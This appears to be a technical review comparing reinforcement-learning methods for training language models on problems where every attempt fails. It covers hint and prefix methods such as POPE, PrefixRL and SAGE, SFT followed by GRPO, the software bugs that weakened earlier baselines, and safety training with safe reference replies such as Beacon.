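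BEPA has the model re-execute an expert's plan, and RePO has it rewrite an outside solution. Both remove the hint, but the three methods below keep it.

Liao and colleagues compared keeping the hint during training with removing it. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 4,500 problems it had never solved in an earlier run. The model averaged 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when the hint was kept, and 56.5% when the same kind of guided responses were treated as answers to the problem without the hint. This doesn't show that removing a hint is always worse, because the test removed it from every response in the group, whereas BEPA and RePO replace only one of the model's own attempts. The test also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so the hints may have helped partly by shortening the work.

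### The shortest useful prefix

POPE, a method by Qu and colleagues, gives the model the opening of a solution written by a person or another reliable source. Before training, they cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and let the model continue from each cut. They keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.

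The prefix goes into the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Training uses equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts, and each prompt has its own group of eight rollouts. The model never trains on the prefix. A guided success has no direct effect on the advantages in the unguided group, so eight unguided failures still give no update. Guided training has to make an unguided success likely enough to appear in the samples.

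The researchers turned to hints after the entropy bonus, looser clipping and other remedies failed. Looser clipping made entropy grow, which they attribute to how rarely the model succeeds on hard problems. One update can sharply raise the probability of a few unlikely tokens in a rare success, but it cannot make the whole response likely. In reasoning models, those tokens are often words such as "wait" or "maybe", which many continuations could plausibly follow, so the model becomes less certain without learning the solution.

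They also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Under this objective, each correct rollout among n gets a weight of k/n. A wrong one gets k/n times the chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts, drawn at random, include a correct one. If every rollout fails, that chance is zero, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The objective can also shrink the difference in weight between a rare success and the failures around it. With one correct rollout in eight and k = 4, the correct one gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.21. With k = 8, they all get 1. In the experiments, a larger k consistently gave worse results.

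Adding easy problems to the hard ones had held back progress on the hard ones, and a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem reproduced this. Adding an unrelated easy problem considerably slowed learning on the hard problem, while adding a guided version of the hard problem sped it up. Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving on problems that already earn reward, at the expense of those that earn none.

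### What POPE gained

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, each limited to 32,000 tokens. The table gives its unaided accuracy on these problems, the 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, a harder American competition.

| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME, one attempt | HMMT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
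| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guided versions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with guided versions | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same, with guided versions | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

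Guidance most clearly improves accuracy on hard problems when the training set also contains many easy ones. Without guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems cuts single-attempt accuracy on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. With guidance, accuracy on the hard set is 14.0% even with the easy problems added. Real training sets usually mix difficulties, so preventing this drop could matter more than the two-point gain from guidance when the model trains on hard problems alone.

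The benefit on the competitions is smaller and less consistent. Most of the improvement on the AIME comes from the easy problems, and with 1,000 of them guidance adds only 0.1 points. On the HMMT, guidance adds 3.4 points with one attempt, and with 16 attempts it raises the score by 10.3 points, from 60.1% to 70.4%. The HMMT has 30 problems, so 3.4 points is about one problem.

The starting model had failed each of the hard problems 128 times, but in the new evaluation it solved 7.4% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Selecting problems by past failures also includes some on which the model was merely unlucky. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made substantial progress without a hint. The scores for the hard set were also measured on training problems, so they could partly reflect memorized answers. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on these human solutions, so they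 did not compare it with POPE.

### How guided success carries over

The paper explains transfer to unguided attempts by dividing a solution into two stages. The model must first reach a promising intermediate state and then finish from there. The hint puts the model in such a state, so training can improve the second stage. An unguided attempt then succeeds whenever the model reaches a similar state by itself.

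Suppose that, without guidance, the model reaches the promising state in 1% of attempts and finishes correctly from there 2% of the time. It then succeeds by this route in 0.02% of attempts, and about 0.16% of groups of eight contain a success. If guided training raises the chance of finishing to 60%, the success rate rises to 0.6%, and 4.7% of groups contain a success. Ordinary GRPO can then also train the model to reach the promising state more often. But if the model reaches that state only once in a million attempts, its success rate by this route can't exceed one in a million, even if it always finishes correctly from there.

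This limit could be serious in safety training. When a model always violates the safety policy, the rare step may be the first few words of a refusal. If a prefix supplies those words and stays in the prompt, the update does not train the model to produce them.

Qu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes the first stage easier than it looks, because reasoning models check their work, return to earlier steps and start again. A guided attempt can therefore pass through states close to the start of the problem, which the model could also reach without the hint. Training then rewards those states.

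They tested this with a new instruction that told the model to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. Performance on guided problems improved, but the share of unguided problems solved within 32 attempts fell. In one example, the model trained with the original instruction used several ideas from the prefix when it later worked unaided, while the model trained with the new instruction did not.

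The result supports the idea that revisiting the hint helps transfer, but the reason may be simpler than overlapping states. When the model restates part of the prefix, that text belongs to its own response, so training makes it more likely if the response succeeds. Under the original instruction, POPE can therefore train on the model's paraphrase of the human solution, though never on the solution word for word. The new instruction forbids that paraphrase. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

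### Prefixes from old attempts

*Reuse your FLOPs* introduces PrefixRL, which takes its prefixes from correct answers that a model has already produced. In the main experiments, the researchers sampled from the starting model until it solved each problem once. They cut each correct answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and used each opening as the start of a new answer, which the model then completed. The gradient covers only the new text, so this method also keeps the hint. Training used 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 original ones.

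The problems were ones that Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning on long reasoning, had failed in all 512 attempts. But the method starts from one correct answer to each problem, so none of them was truly impossible. At a success rate of one in 5,000, finding that answer takes 5,000 attempts on average. The method makes good use of rare successes that have already been found. If there are none, the prefix has to come from another source.

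When prefixed problems are added, the training objective is the sum of the success rates on the prefixed and original problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* proves that any policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the success rate on the original problems. The proof assumes that one policy in the class under study can reproduce every stored correct answer exactly. That policy succeeds on all the problems, with or without a prefix, so any policy that maximizes the sum must also succeed on all of them.

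This is correct, but it does not show whether training will find the best solutions. The same argument would apply to adding easy problems to hard ones, provided one policy could solve them all. Yet in Qu and colleagues' experiments, easy problems slowed progress on the hard ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* also states that PrefixRL's gradients differ from those of standard reinforcement learning, even though the two methods have the same best solutions.

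A second theorem addresses speed. For an idealized version of PrefixRL, the gap to the best policy after T updates is at most on the order of

√(KL / T) + √(log(T × |F| / δ) / N)

KL measures how far the starting policy is from one that reproduces the stored answers. N is the number of completions per update, |F| is the number of candidate functions for estimating future reward, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the trainer found each answer within R attempts, KL grows only with the logarithm of R, which is about 7 for 1,000 attempts and 14 for a million. Unlike the idealized method, the practical one has no separate estimate of future reward, and it uses a few fixed prefixes instead of drawing them from every point in the stored answers.

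The theoretical advantage is largest when a problem resembles a password. Suppose the only correct answer is one 20-bit string. A model that guesses at random has about a one in a million chance of finding it and gets no credit for a partly correct string. Given the first 19 bits, it needs to guess only one. Once it has learned the last bit, it can learn the one before it, and so on back to the start. But this requires prefixes of every length. If the shortest prefix were 40% of the string, the model would still have to guess those first 8 bits unaided, with a one in 256 chance of success.

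### Learning without the original problem

A language model can do better than the password example because its answers to different prompts share parameters. The PrefixRL experiments tested this by leaving the original, unprefixed problems out of training. Performance improved first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. The paper calls this back-generalization.

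Transfer was weaker when the hint gave away most of the solution, because the model had too little of the problem left to practise on. When trained with only very long prefixes, the model needed up to 800 steps to show measurable gains on the original problems. When those prefixes came from Qwen3-4B instead of Llama itself, transfer remained limited even then.

The researchers also tracked keywords to see which methods the model used on two problems. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's answers with a prefix used it at first. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet grew from under 2%. The same changes appeared in answers without a prefix. A prefix can therefore help the model earn its first rewards even if it points to a poor method, because successes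 and failures can later teach the model to prefer a better one.

In a further experiment, the model saw a different problem and its worked solution before the problem it had to solve. The example was about friendships in a group and the target problem was about scheduling games in a sports league, but both require counting connections. After training on the league problem with the friendship example in view, the model solved the league problem within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary training on the league problem alone. It also solved the friendship problem, which it had not been trained to solve, 60% of the time. An unrelated geometry example gave no such benefit. Training barely raised the probability that the model assigned to the worked friendship solution, so the model had not simply memorized its wording. These results are striking, but they come from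 only three problems.

### PrefixRL compared with LUFFY

*Reuse your FLOPs* reports that PrefixRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on the HMMT. PrefixRL beat the baselines, including ordinary reinforcement learning and LUFFY, by more than ten points, and this lead generally grew when the models had more attempts.

The researchers tuned LUFFY's shaping constant but took its learning rate, entropy bonus and training length from the published recipe. This is a fairer test than an untuned reproduction, but the published settings came from different models and a training set with many easier problems.

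Another baseline inserted the stored answer only when all of the model's own attempts failed, and weighted the answer's tokens with clipped importance ratios. Some of these weights were as low as 0.001, which kept the gradient small at first. Later the gradient spiked and training collapsed. PrefixRL's gradients were larger on average and less noisy, partly because the model had less text to write. On these problems, the stored answer helped more when the model continued from a prefix of it than when the model was trained to reproduce it.

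The prefixes could come from a different model than the one being trained. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B helped Llama about as much as Llama's own. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, and they took more compute to collect because Llama needed more attempts to find correct answers.

### Hints written by the model

SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, replaces the fixed prefix with a short plan. The model reads a reference solution and describes the procedure without working through the solution. The hints have three levels, each more informative than the last.

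For every problem, the model first samples a full group without a hint. If all the responses fail, it writes a level-one hint and samples a new group, moving to a stronger hint only if that group also fails. Sampling stops at the first group with a success, or after level three, and all the responses in the final group share the same hint. A problem can therefore take up to 32 rollouts, where GRPO would use eight. As the model improves, it solves more problems without a hint, and in a run with Llama-3.2-3B, hints were used less often as training went on.

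SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, chooses the hint level from the problem's success rate in the previous pass through the data. If the rate was below 35%, the hint becomes one level stronger. The rule never weakens a hint, so once a problem has received one, the model never again trains on that problem without a hint.

Liao and colleagues show that mixed groups are most common when the hint gives the model a success rate of 50%. The rate doesn't need to be exactly 50%, because with eight rollouts about 90% of groups are still mixed at a success rate of 25% or 75%. But this calculation measures only how often training produces an update. Two hints can give the same success rate, one by suggesting a useful method and the other by revealing most of the answer, and the second may teach the model much less about solving the problem alone.

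By the same calculation, one well-chosen hint per group works better than alternating between extremes. If the trainer gives half the groups a useless hint and the other half a hint that reveals the answer, the average success rate is also 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures.

Other methods combine guided and unguided responses in one group. Scaf-GRPO does this with hints from a stronger model, and *MOER* uses expert prefixes together with mixed groups. Liao and colleagues object that each response is then compared with an average over responses to different prompts. This mainly adds noise, as other baseline shifts do, if the update uses the prompt that produced each response. It is a larger problem if the trainer removes the hint before the update.

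### What self-written hints gained

The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks of the three models that Liao and colleagues trained, and the training time for Qwen2.5-7B relative to GRPO.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% | none |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% | 1.0 |
| LUFFY | 14.7% | 41.7% | 60.6% | 1.2 |
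| Scaf-GRPO, hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% | 1.5 |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0% | 41.9% | 68.9% | 1.2 |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 |

SAGE beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points but took more than twice as long. A GRPO run with the same computing time would have been a fairer comparison, since extra rollouts also turn some all-failure groups into mixed ones. SAGE-Light beat GRPO by 0.2 to 1.1 points and took about a fifth longer. The researchers reported the best of several checkpoints on the test benchmarks for each method, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

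LUFFY made two of the three models worse than they were before training. It was especially harmful to Qwen3-4B, which was already well trained. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces apparently hurt this model more than it helped, while hints let it keep its own way of reasoning.

Hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, gave slightly worse results than no hints. Liao and colleagues suggest that these hints revealed too much, since the runs that used them also had the lowest entropy. A hint probably needs to suit the model that will use it. In a separate test on the 4,500 unsolved problems, new hints from the current model gave scores 2.0 points higher than a fixed set of ten hints written before training, which gave scores 0.9 points higher than a single fixed hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues, adapts hints further by also training the model that writes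 them.

SAGE needs a reference solution for each problem, but it does not need a stronger model to write its hints. Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct answer for 40.2% of training problems with GRPO and 30.0% with SAGE. The SAGE figure appears to count successes with a hint, so for those 30.0% of problems, even three levels of hints did not produce a correct answer to learn from.

For Qwen3-4B, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, about 45 problems, but accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most of that gain probably came from problems the model could already solve sometimes, where a hint made a group useful for training when every response had failed by chance.

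## Do these methods beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations first?

A trainer who has a reference solution for every problem can use the older procedure of SFT on all the solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, with nothing inserted into the groups. Several papers on mixed methods such as LUFFY reported better results than this procedure, but software bugs had weakened the SFT runs in some of their comparisons. With the bugs fixed, fine-tuning first beats all five mixed methods in the main mathematics comparison. This result depends on having good solutions to imitate, and it leaves open what to do about prompts the model still fails afterwards.

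### Why fine-tuning first also removes failed groups

After a few epochs of SFT on the solutions, the model can usually generate some successful answers itself, so GRPO has successful answers to compare with failed ones. If the success rate on a prompt rises from near zero to 60%, the chance that all eight rollouts fail drops from almost 100% to 0.07%.

Fine-tuning first also confines the bias of imitation to the first stage. In the second stage, every response comes from the current policy, so the trainer needs no teacher probabilities or shaping function. But SFT, like LUFFY, imitates the reference on every prompt, and too much imitation can make the model's answers too uniform for reinforcement learning to improve. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trains 3-billion-parameter models on math problems about signals, reports noticeably lower accuracy when reinforcement learning started from the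 final SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one.

### Two bugs in the baselines

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trace much of SFT's apparent weakness to two bugs in open-source training software.

The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use. A batch of demonstrations often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. DeepSpeed can save more memory by running the optimizer, which computes the update, on the CPU. After a change made in September 2024, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradients to the optimizer in that configuration. If the software splits 64 demonstrations into eight micro-batches, the model learns from only eight demonstrations, and no error message appears. The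 bug affected OpenRLHF, the program Yan and colleagues used for their SFT baseline, as well as TRL and Llama-Factory.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. SFT should average over all response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 1,000 response tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as each token in the second.

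Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent program | 53.8 |

The close match between the repaired program and verl is good evidence that the diagnosis is right. DeepSpeed has since adopted the fix.

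The optimizer bug made the comparisons unfair because it hurt only the SFT baselines. The mixed methods run in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. Early versions of verl did have the averaging bug, so it may also have lowered some published scores for mixed methods. Limozin and colleagues fixed that bug in their reruns of two of these methods.

SRFT, a method by Fu and colleagues, combines the SFT and reinforcement-learning losses in every batch and weights them according to the model's entropy. Its SFT baseline was weak for a different reason. It used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size of LUFFY's SFT recipe. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT with these settings, it averaged 48.3 instead of 53.8. SRFT's lead on the same six benchmarks shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1 against the better-tuned baseline.

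### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran the full procedure on LUFFY's training set, with three passes of SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO. They compared it with LUFFY, SRFT, HPT, ReLIFT and Prefix-RFT. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model has handled poorly. Prefix-RFT lets the model continue from the opening of a reference solution and trains on the combined text. All scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

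| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

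On mathematics, SFT alone beats LUFFY and ReLIFT and comes within a point of HPT and SRFT. Following SFT with reinforcement learning adds 4.8 points, which puts the full procedure 3.8 points ahead of SRFT.

SRFT is still ahead on the knowledge benchmarks, which cover subjects outside the training data. SFT alone does badly there, mostly because it scores only 24.6% on GPQA-diamond, a four-option test on which guessing would give 25%. The second stage, 500 steps of GRPO, raised this to 40.6%, about the same as LUFFY, so it also improves the model's performance outside mathematics.

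Limozin and colleagues also claim that their procedure needs less computation, but this holds only for the version with 50 steps of GRPO. They estimate that SFT followed by those 50 steps takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. By the same formula, SFT with 500 steps takes about 14.5 × 10¹⁹, more than twice LUFFY's total. The 50-step version, which used a higher learning rate, still beat SRFT by 2.4 points on mathematics, so it is probably the more useful result for someone with limited compute.

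Their conclusion that the reported gains of mixed methods come from weak baselines rather than better methods is too broad. LUFFY also beat an ordinary GRPO run by 4.6 points in its own paper, and a bug in the SFT software cannot explain that gain. The corrected scores do undermine the claim that mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning on them first.

### The larger gap on Llama

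Llama-3.1-8B, whose original training included much less mathematics, is closer to a model that always fails. Across five mathematics benchmarks, SFT alone averaged 33.9, and SFT followed by GRPO averaged 43.7. The best mixed method, HPT, averaged 21.5, and LUFFY averaged 14.4.

Limozin and colleagues attribute the gap to how often the model earned a reward. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with a success rate of about 60% on the training problems. Under the mixed methods they reran, the success rate started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. These methods have to teach the model mathematics and refine its reasoning at the same time. Limozin and colleagues argue that the rollouts, most of which earn no reward early in training, dilute the signal from the demonstrations.

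The first part of this explanation fits the data well, but dilution is unlikely to be the whole cause. When every rollout fails, HPT trains on the reference alone, yet it still finished 12.4 points behind SFT. The amount and strength of imitation may matter more. SFT went through every demonstration three times, with a learning rate 50 times that of the GRPO stage. LUFFY's original recipe used each trace about 1.4 times and gave its unlikely tokens very little weight. No experiment gave the methods equal exposure to the demonstrations, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain if they had it.

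The prompt format also differed. The published scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from a simplified format, because earlier researchers found that Llama could not follow the longer one. But the format probably explains little of a 22-point gap, since the methods scored between 16.2 and 21.5 with the simplified format, and LUFFY and ReLIFT scored 14.4 and 15.6 in the reruns.

### How firm the ranking is

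Limozin and colleagues ran their own procedure three times but LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. They argue that the gaps between methods are much larger than the variation between their own three runs. But that variation may not show how much the mixed methods' scores vary, because those methods have often been unstable. LUFFY's average on the same model and training set is 50.1 in its own paper, 49.8 in HPT's, 48.4 in *MOER* and 46.3 in Limozin and colleagues' rerun. This spread of 3.8 points is as large as their procedure's lead over SRFT, which makes that lead less certain. The lead over LUFFY is secure, since even LUFFY's best score is 6.9 points below their procedure's 57.0.

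The evidence also covers only one training set, one subject and two models of similar size. *MOER*, published about six months later, reports 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 49.1 for its own mixed method. Its scores for ordinary reinforcement learning are identical to those of Yan and colleagues on every benchmark where the two can be compared here, including Minerva, OlympiadBench and all three knowledge tests. *MOER* therefore probably copied its SFT baselines, which include the effects of the bug, from the same source rather than checking them independently. It does not cite the corrected results, and its own score is 3.1 points below that of corrected SFT alone.

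*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides some evidence that training on demonstrations and rollouts at the same time can beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations first, at least when the two updates are computed separately. At each step, its method runs SFT and reinforcement learning from the same parameters, on different batches, and averages the results. Among methods with one demonstration per problem, it solved the highest share of problems at least once in 32 attempts at every checkpoint tested, ahead of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. That measure depends on variety as well as accuracy, so the result need not conflict with the single-attempt scores above.

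The most important missing experiment is adding references or hints after SFT. A model with an average success rate of 60% or 80% may still fail almost every time on some prompts, and the comparison doesn't test the methods on only those prompts. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed stage might help after proper SFT. By then, the model would already have trained on each reference three times, so a hint or a solution in the model's own words might help more than another copy of the reference.

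*MOER* includes a related ablation, but it started from the base model. Replacing one failed rollout with the reference averaged 47.1, compared with 48.6 when every group included the reference. This is another reason to doubt that restricting insertion to groups in which every response fails is enough by itself to make a mixed method competitive.

### Mixed runs that collapsed

Instability is a practical argument against mixing, even without a comparison with SFT. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* ran LUFFY on about 10,000 questions from several subjects, with references written by OpenAI's o3. The same experiments included Critique-GRPO, a method in which the model revises its own answer after a critique. Training collapsed with both methods soon after step 100 of 400.

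The published scores understate the damage because they come from each run's best checkpoint. On Qwen2.5-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.5 across 12 benchmarks and Critique-GRPO 50.6, compared with 52.3 for ordinary GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. Training on text from a teacher unlike the model cannot be the only cause of the lower scores, since the model wrote Critique-GRPO's revisions itself. The LUFFY and Critique-GRPO runs also lacked the clipping and KL penalty used in the ordinary GRPO runs.

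The new method in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* also lacked these safeguards, but it remained stable. It adds a revised answer only when none of the model's seven attempts meets every grading criterion. Adding one to every group lowered its average from 55.8 to 53.8, which is evidence for adding answers only to failed groups when the model writes those answers. The experiments did not include SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether that would have done better.

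In *MOER*'s run of LUFFY on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model scored 60.7% on MMLU-Pro but 2.7% on ARC-c and 1.0% on GPQA-diamond. The last two scores are far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost the knowledge.

### When demonstrations make poor targets

Fine-tuning first can also fail badly. Qu and colleagues tried it with human solutions on the 256 hard problems from their POPE experiments. In the table, "human opening" means fine-tuning on the start of a human solution followed by the model's own correct completion.

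| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, one attempt | 2025 AIME, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% |
| SFT on human opening and model's completion | 5.1% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 49.6% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 53.1% |

Both kinds of SFT made the model much worse on the AIME, although the paper does not make entirely clear whether the SFT scores include a later stage of reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Qu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after the second kind of SFT, and the model solved virtually no more hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone. Entropy had collapsed during SFT and stayed low, so the model kept producing nearly the same attempts. Stopping SFT early did not fix this, because the model then did not write reliably in either its own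 style or that of the solutions.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used very different data and models. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 long solutions from a reasoning model to train models that were weak at competition mathematics. Qu and colleagues used 256 human solutions to train a model that already solved nearly half of the AIME. Those solutions leave out most of the checking and backtracking that a reasoning model does. That model therefore had much less to learn from SFT and more ability to lose. Qu and colleagues agree that SFT often works as a first stage when the demonstrations are of high quality.

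They also expect hints to be of limited help when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. A partial solution may not help a model that cannot understand or use it, and the trainer may then have to train the model on the solution text instead.

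## Can a safe reference correct a model that always violates?

Safe replies to harmful requests are easier to obtain than solutions to hard mathematics problems, because many models that comply with such requests can also write a refusal when prompted to. Training on these replies makes models safer. Beacon, a method that adds a safe reference for every harmful prompt, reduced one model's safety error to 1.88%, compared with 15.52% for GRPO, though about four-fifths of that advantage remained without the references. Beacon also keeps the references outside the group whose rewards GRPO compares, so its results don't show what a safe reply would do inside a group where every response is a violation.

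### Groups with no safe response

Chen and colleagues, who developed Beacon, first trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with ordinary GRPO, scoring each response as safe or unsafe. In half the groups, all eight responses were unsafe, so the reward produced no update.

The model probably violates nearly every time on some prompts and much less often on others. In a related run on Qwen3-8B, 24% of the responses to harmful prompts were safe. If every prompt had the same 24% chance of a safe response, only 11% of groups would contain no safe response. This inference assumes the runs are comparable.

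Chen and colleagues argue that training makes this worse. As a model's behaviour becomes more consistent, its chance of a safe response to each prompt moves towards 0 or 1, and groups with both safe and unsafe responses become rare.

They also found that on difficult prompts the share of unsafe responses stayed high while the violations became more varied, a pattern they call unsafe diversification. They measured this variety with semantic entropy, which is low when responses all mean much the same thing and high when they are spread over many meanings.

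### Why violations can become more varied

When every reward in a group is equal, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still act on the policy. Chen and colleagues ask which distribution maximizes these two terms if the policy can reach only unsafe responses. The answer is

new probability of a response ∝ (its starting probability)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. If both weights are positive, α is below 1, which makes likely responses less likely and unlikely ones more likely. Beacon's experiments set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5 and the new probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the old ones. Three violations with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would end at about 70%, 22% and 7%. The model would violate as often as before, in more varied ways.

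The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model cannot produce a safe response. If it can, the same formula raises that response's probability too. In the earlier three-response example, the safe reply would rise from 0.1% to 2.2%, and the chance of seeing it in a group of eight would rise from 0.8% to 16%. The example overstates the entropy bonus's benefit, because a real model would spread its probability over vastly more responses. Qu and colleagues found that an entropy bonus barely helped on hard mathematics problems.

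The entropy weight of 1 is also unusually large. *Reuse your FLOPs* used a weight of 0.01 and no KL penalty in its reproduction of LUFFY. Chen and colleagues report no run without the entropy bonus, so their experiments don't show that it caused the extra variety. Zero advantages affect any form of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, but this kind of diversification may be much weaker in recipes with little or no entropy bonus.

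### A target outside the group

For each harmful prompt, Beacon maximizes

GRPO objective + λ × (1/T) × sum over reference tokens of log π(token | prompt, earlier reference tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the safe reference, and λ is 1. The sum covers the reference's reasoning, its final answer and the marker that ends the response. Beacon adds this term for every harmful prompt, even if some of the model's own responses are safe.

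Beacon does not add the reference to the group, so the reference has no advantage and does not change the mean or standard deviation of the other rewards. If eight violations get the same score, their advantages are still zero. The violations then receive no group-relative penalty, and the only training signal towards safety comes from imitating the reference's text.

As in HPT, the missing penalty should matter little on prompts where the model almost never succeeds. Using log-likelihood matters more, because it strongly raises the probability of a refusal's unlikely first words, whereas LUFFY's shaping would barely change that probability.

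Beacon's references come from *ThinkSafe*, by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026). *ThinkSafe* puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A frozen copy of the model then writes a reply, and the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 filters out unsafe replies. Training leaves out the instruction, much as RePO removes the original solution from the prompt before training on the rewritten one.

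The model assigns high probability to most of the resulting text. For Qwen3-1.7B, the text's perplexity was 1.55, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 65%. The perplexity was 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset of safe reasoning written by a larger model. But a low average can hide a very unlikely opening. In a 500-token reply with a perplexity of 1.55, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability would account for only 6% of the log-likelihood loss. A refusal in the model's own style can therefore be easy to learn except for the few words that turn the response away from compliance.

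Lee and colleagues also prove that if a fraction p of a model's responses are safe, the KL divergence from the original model to any distribution of only safe responses is at least −log p. The closest such distribution keeps the model's own safe responses in their original proportions. The minimum divergence is 6.9 when one response in a thousand is safe and 20.7 when one in a billion is safe. Between these two cases, the required change triples, while the number of attempts needed to find a safe response grows a millionfold, and a reference removes the need for this search.

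For comparison, they generated training data without the refusal instruction, sampling five responses per prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. Fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen3-8B's safety error slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%, while fine-tuning on data from the instructed model lowered it to 4.5%. The strict filter had much the same effect as discarding failed groups, because a prompt with a 10% chance of a safe response would pass it only once in 100,000 times. Keeping any prompt with at least one safe response in five would retain 41% of such prompts, so this comparison is a weak test of what uninstructed sampling can do.

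Lee and colleagues caution that a base model without earlier safety training may not know how to refuse, even when prompted to. In that case, the model could not write its own safe references, and they would have to come from another source.

### Changing the contrast without adding a target

Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with three methods that change how GRPO computes advantages but don't show the model a safe reply. One is NGRPO, by Nan and colleagues, which adds an imaginary success to each group.

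The second comes from Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, who combine the usual advantage with a comparison to a fixed anchor:

2 × √C × (r − 0.5)

C is the number of constraints in the prompt, and r is the share that the response satisfies. With a single safety rule, every violation gets −1 and every safe response gets +1, so eight violations all receive a penalty. The method then limits the size of both signals and gives more weight to negative values. It also samples the responses in a group at different temperatures to make them more varied. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues designed it for instructions with several constraints that a program can check, such as a required ending or a forbidden word. A response that fails such an instruction overall can still satisfy some of its constraints.

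The third method, *GDPO* (2026), standardizes each kind of reward separately before adding them. This preserves differences between responses that would otherwise have similar totals. But if all the responses get the same safety score, their standardized safety scores are still zero. Any remaining signal comes from other rewards, so we have no particular reason to expect this method to correct a model that always violates.

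The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The safety error is the average of four rates: how often the model responds harmfully to each of three sets of harmful prompts, and how often it refuses harmless prompts. The last column averages only the three harmful-response rates.

| Training method | Safety error | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.57% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 15.52% | 20.0% |
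| NGRPO | 16.09% | 20.6% |
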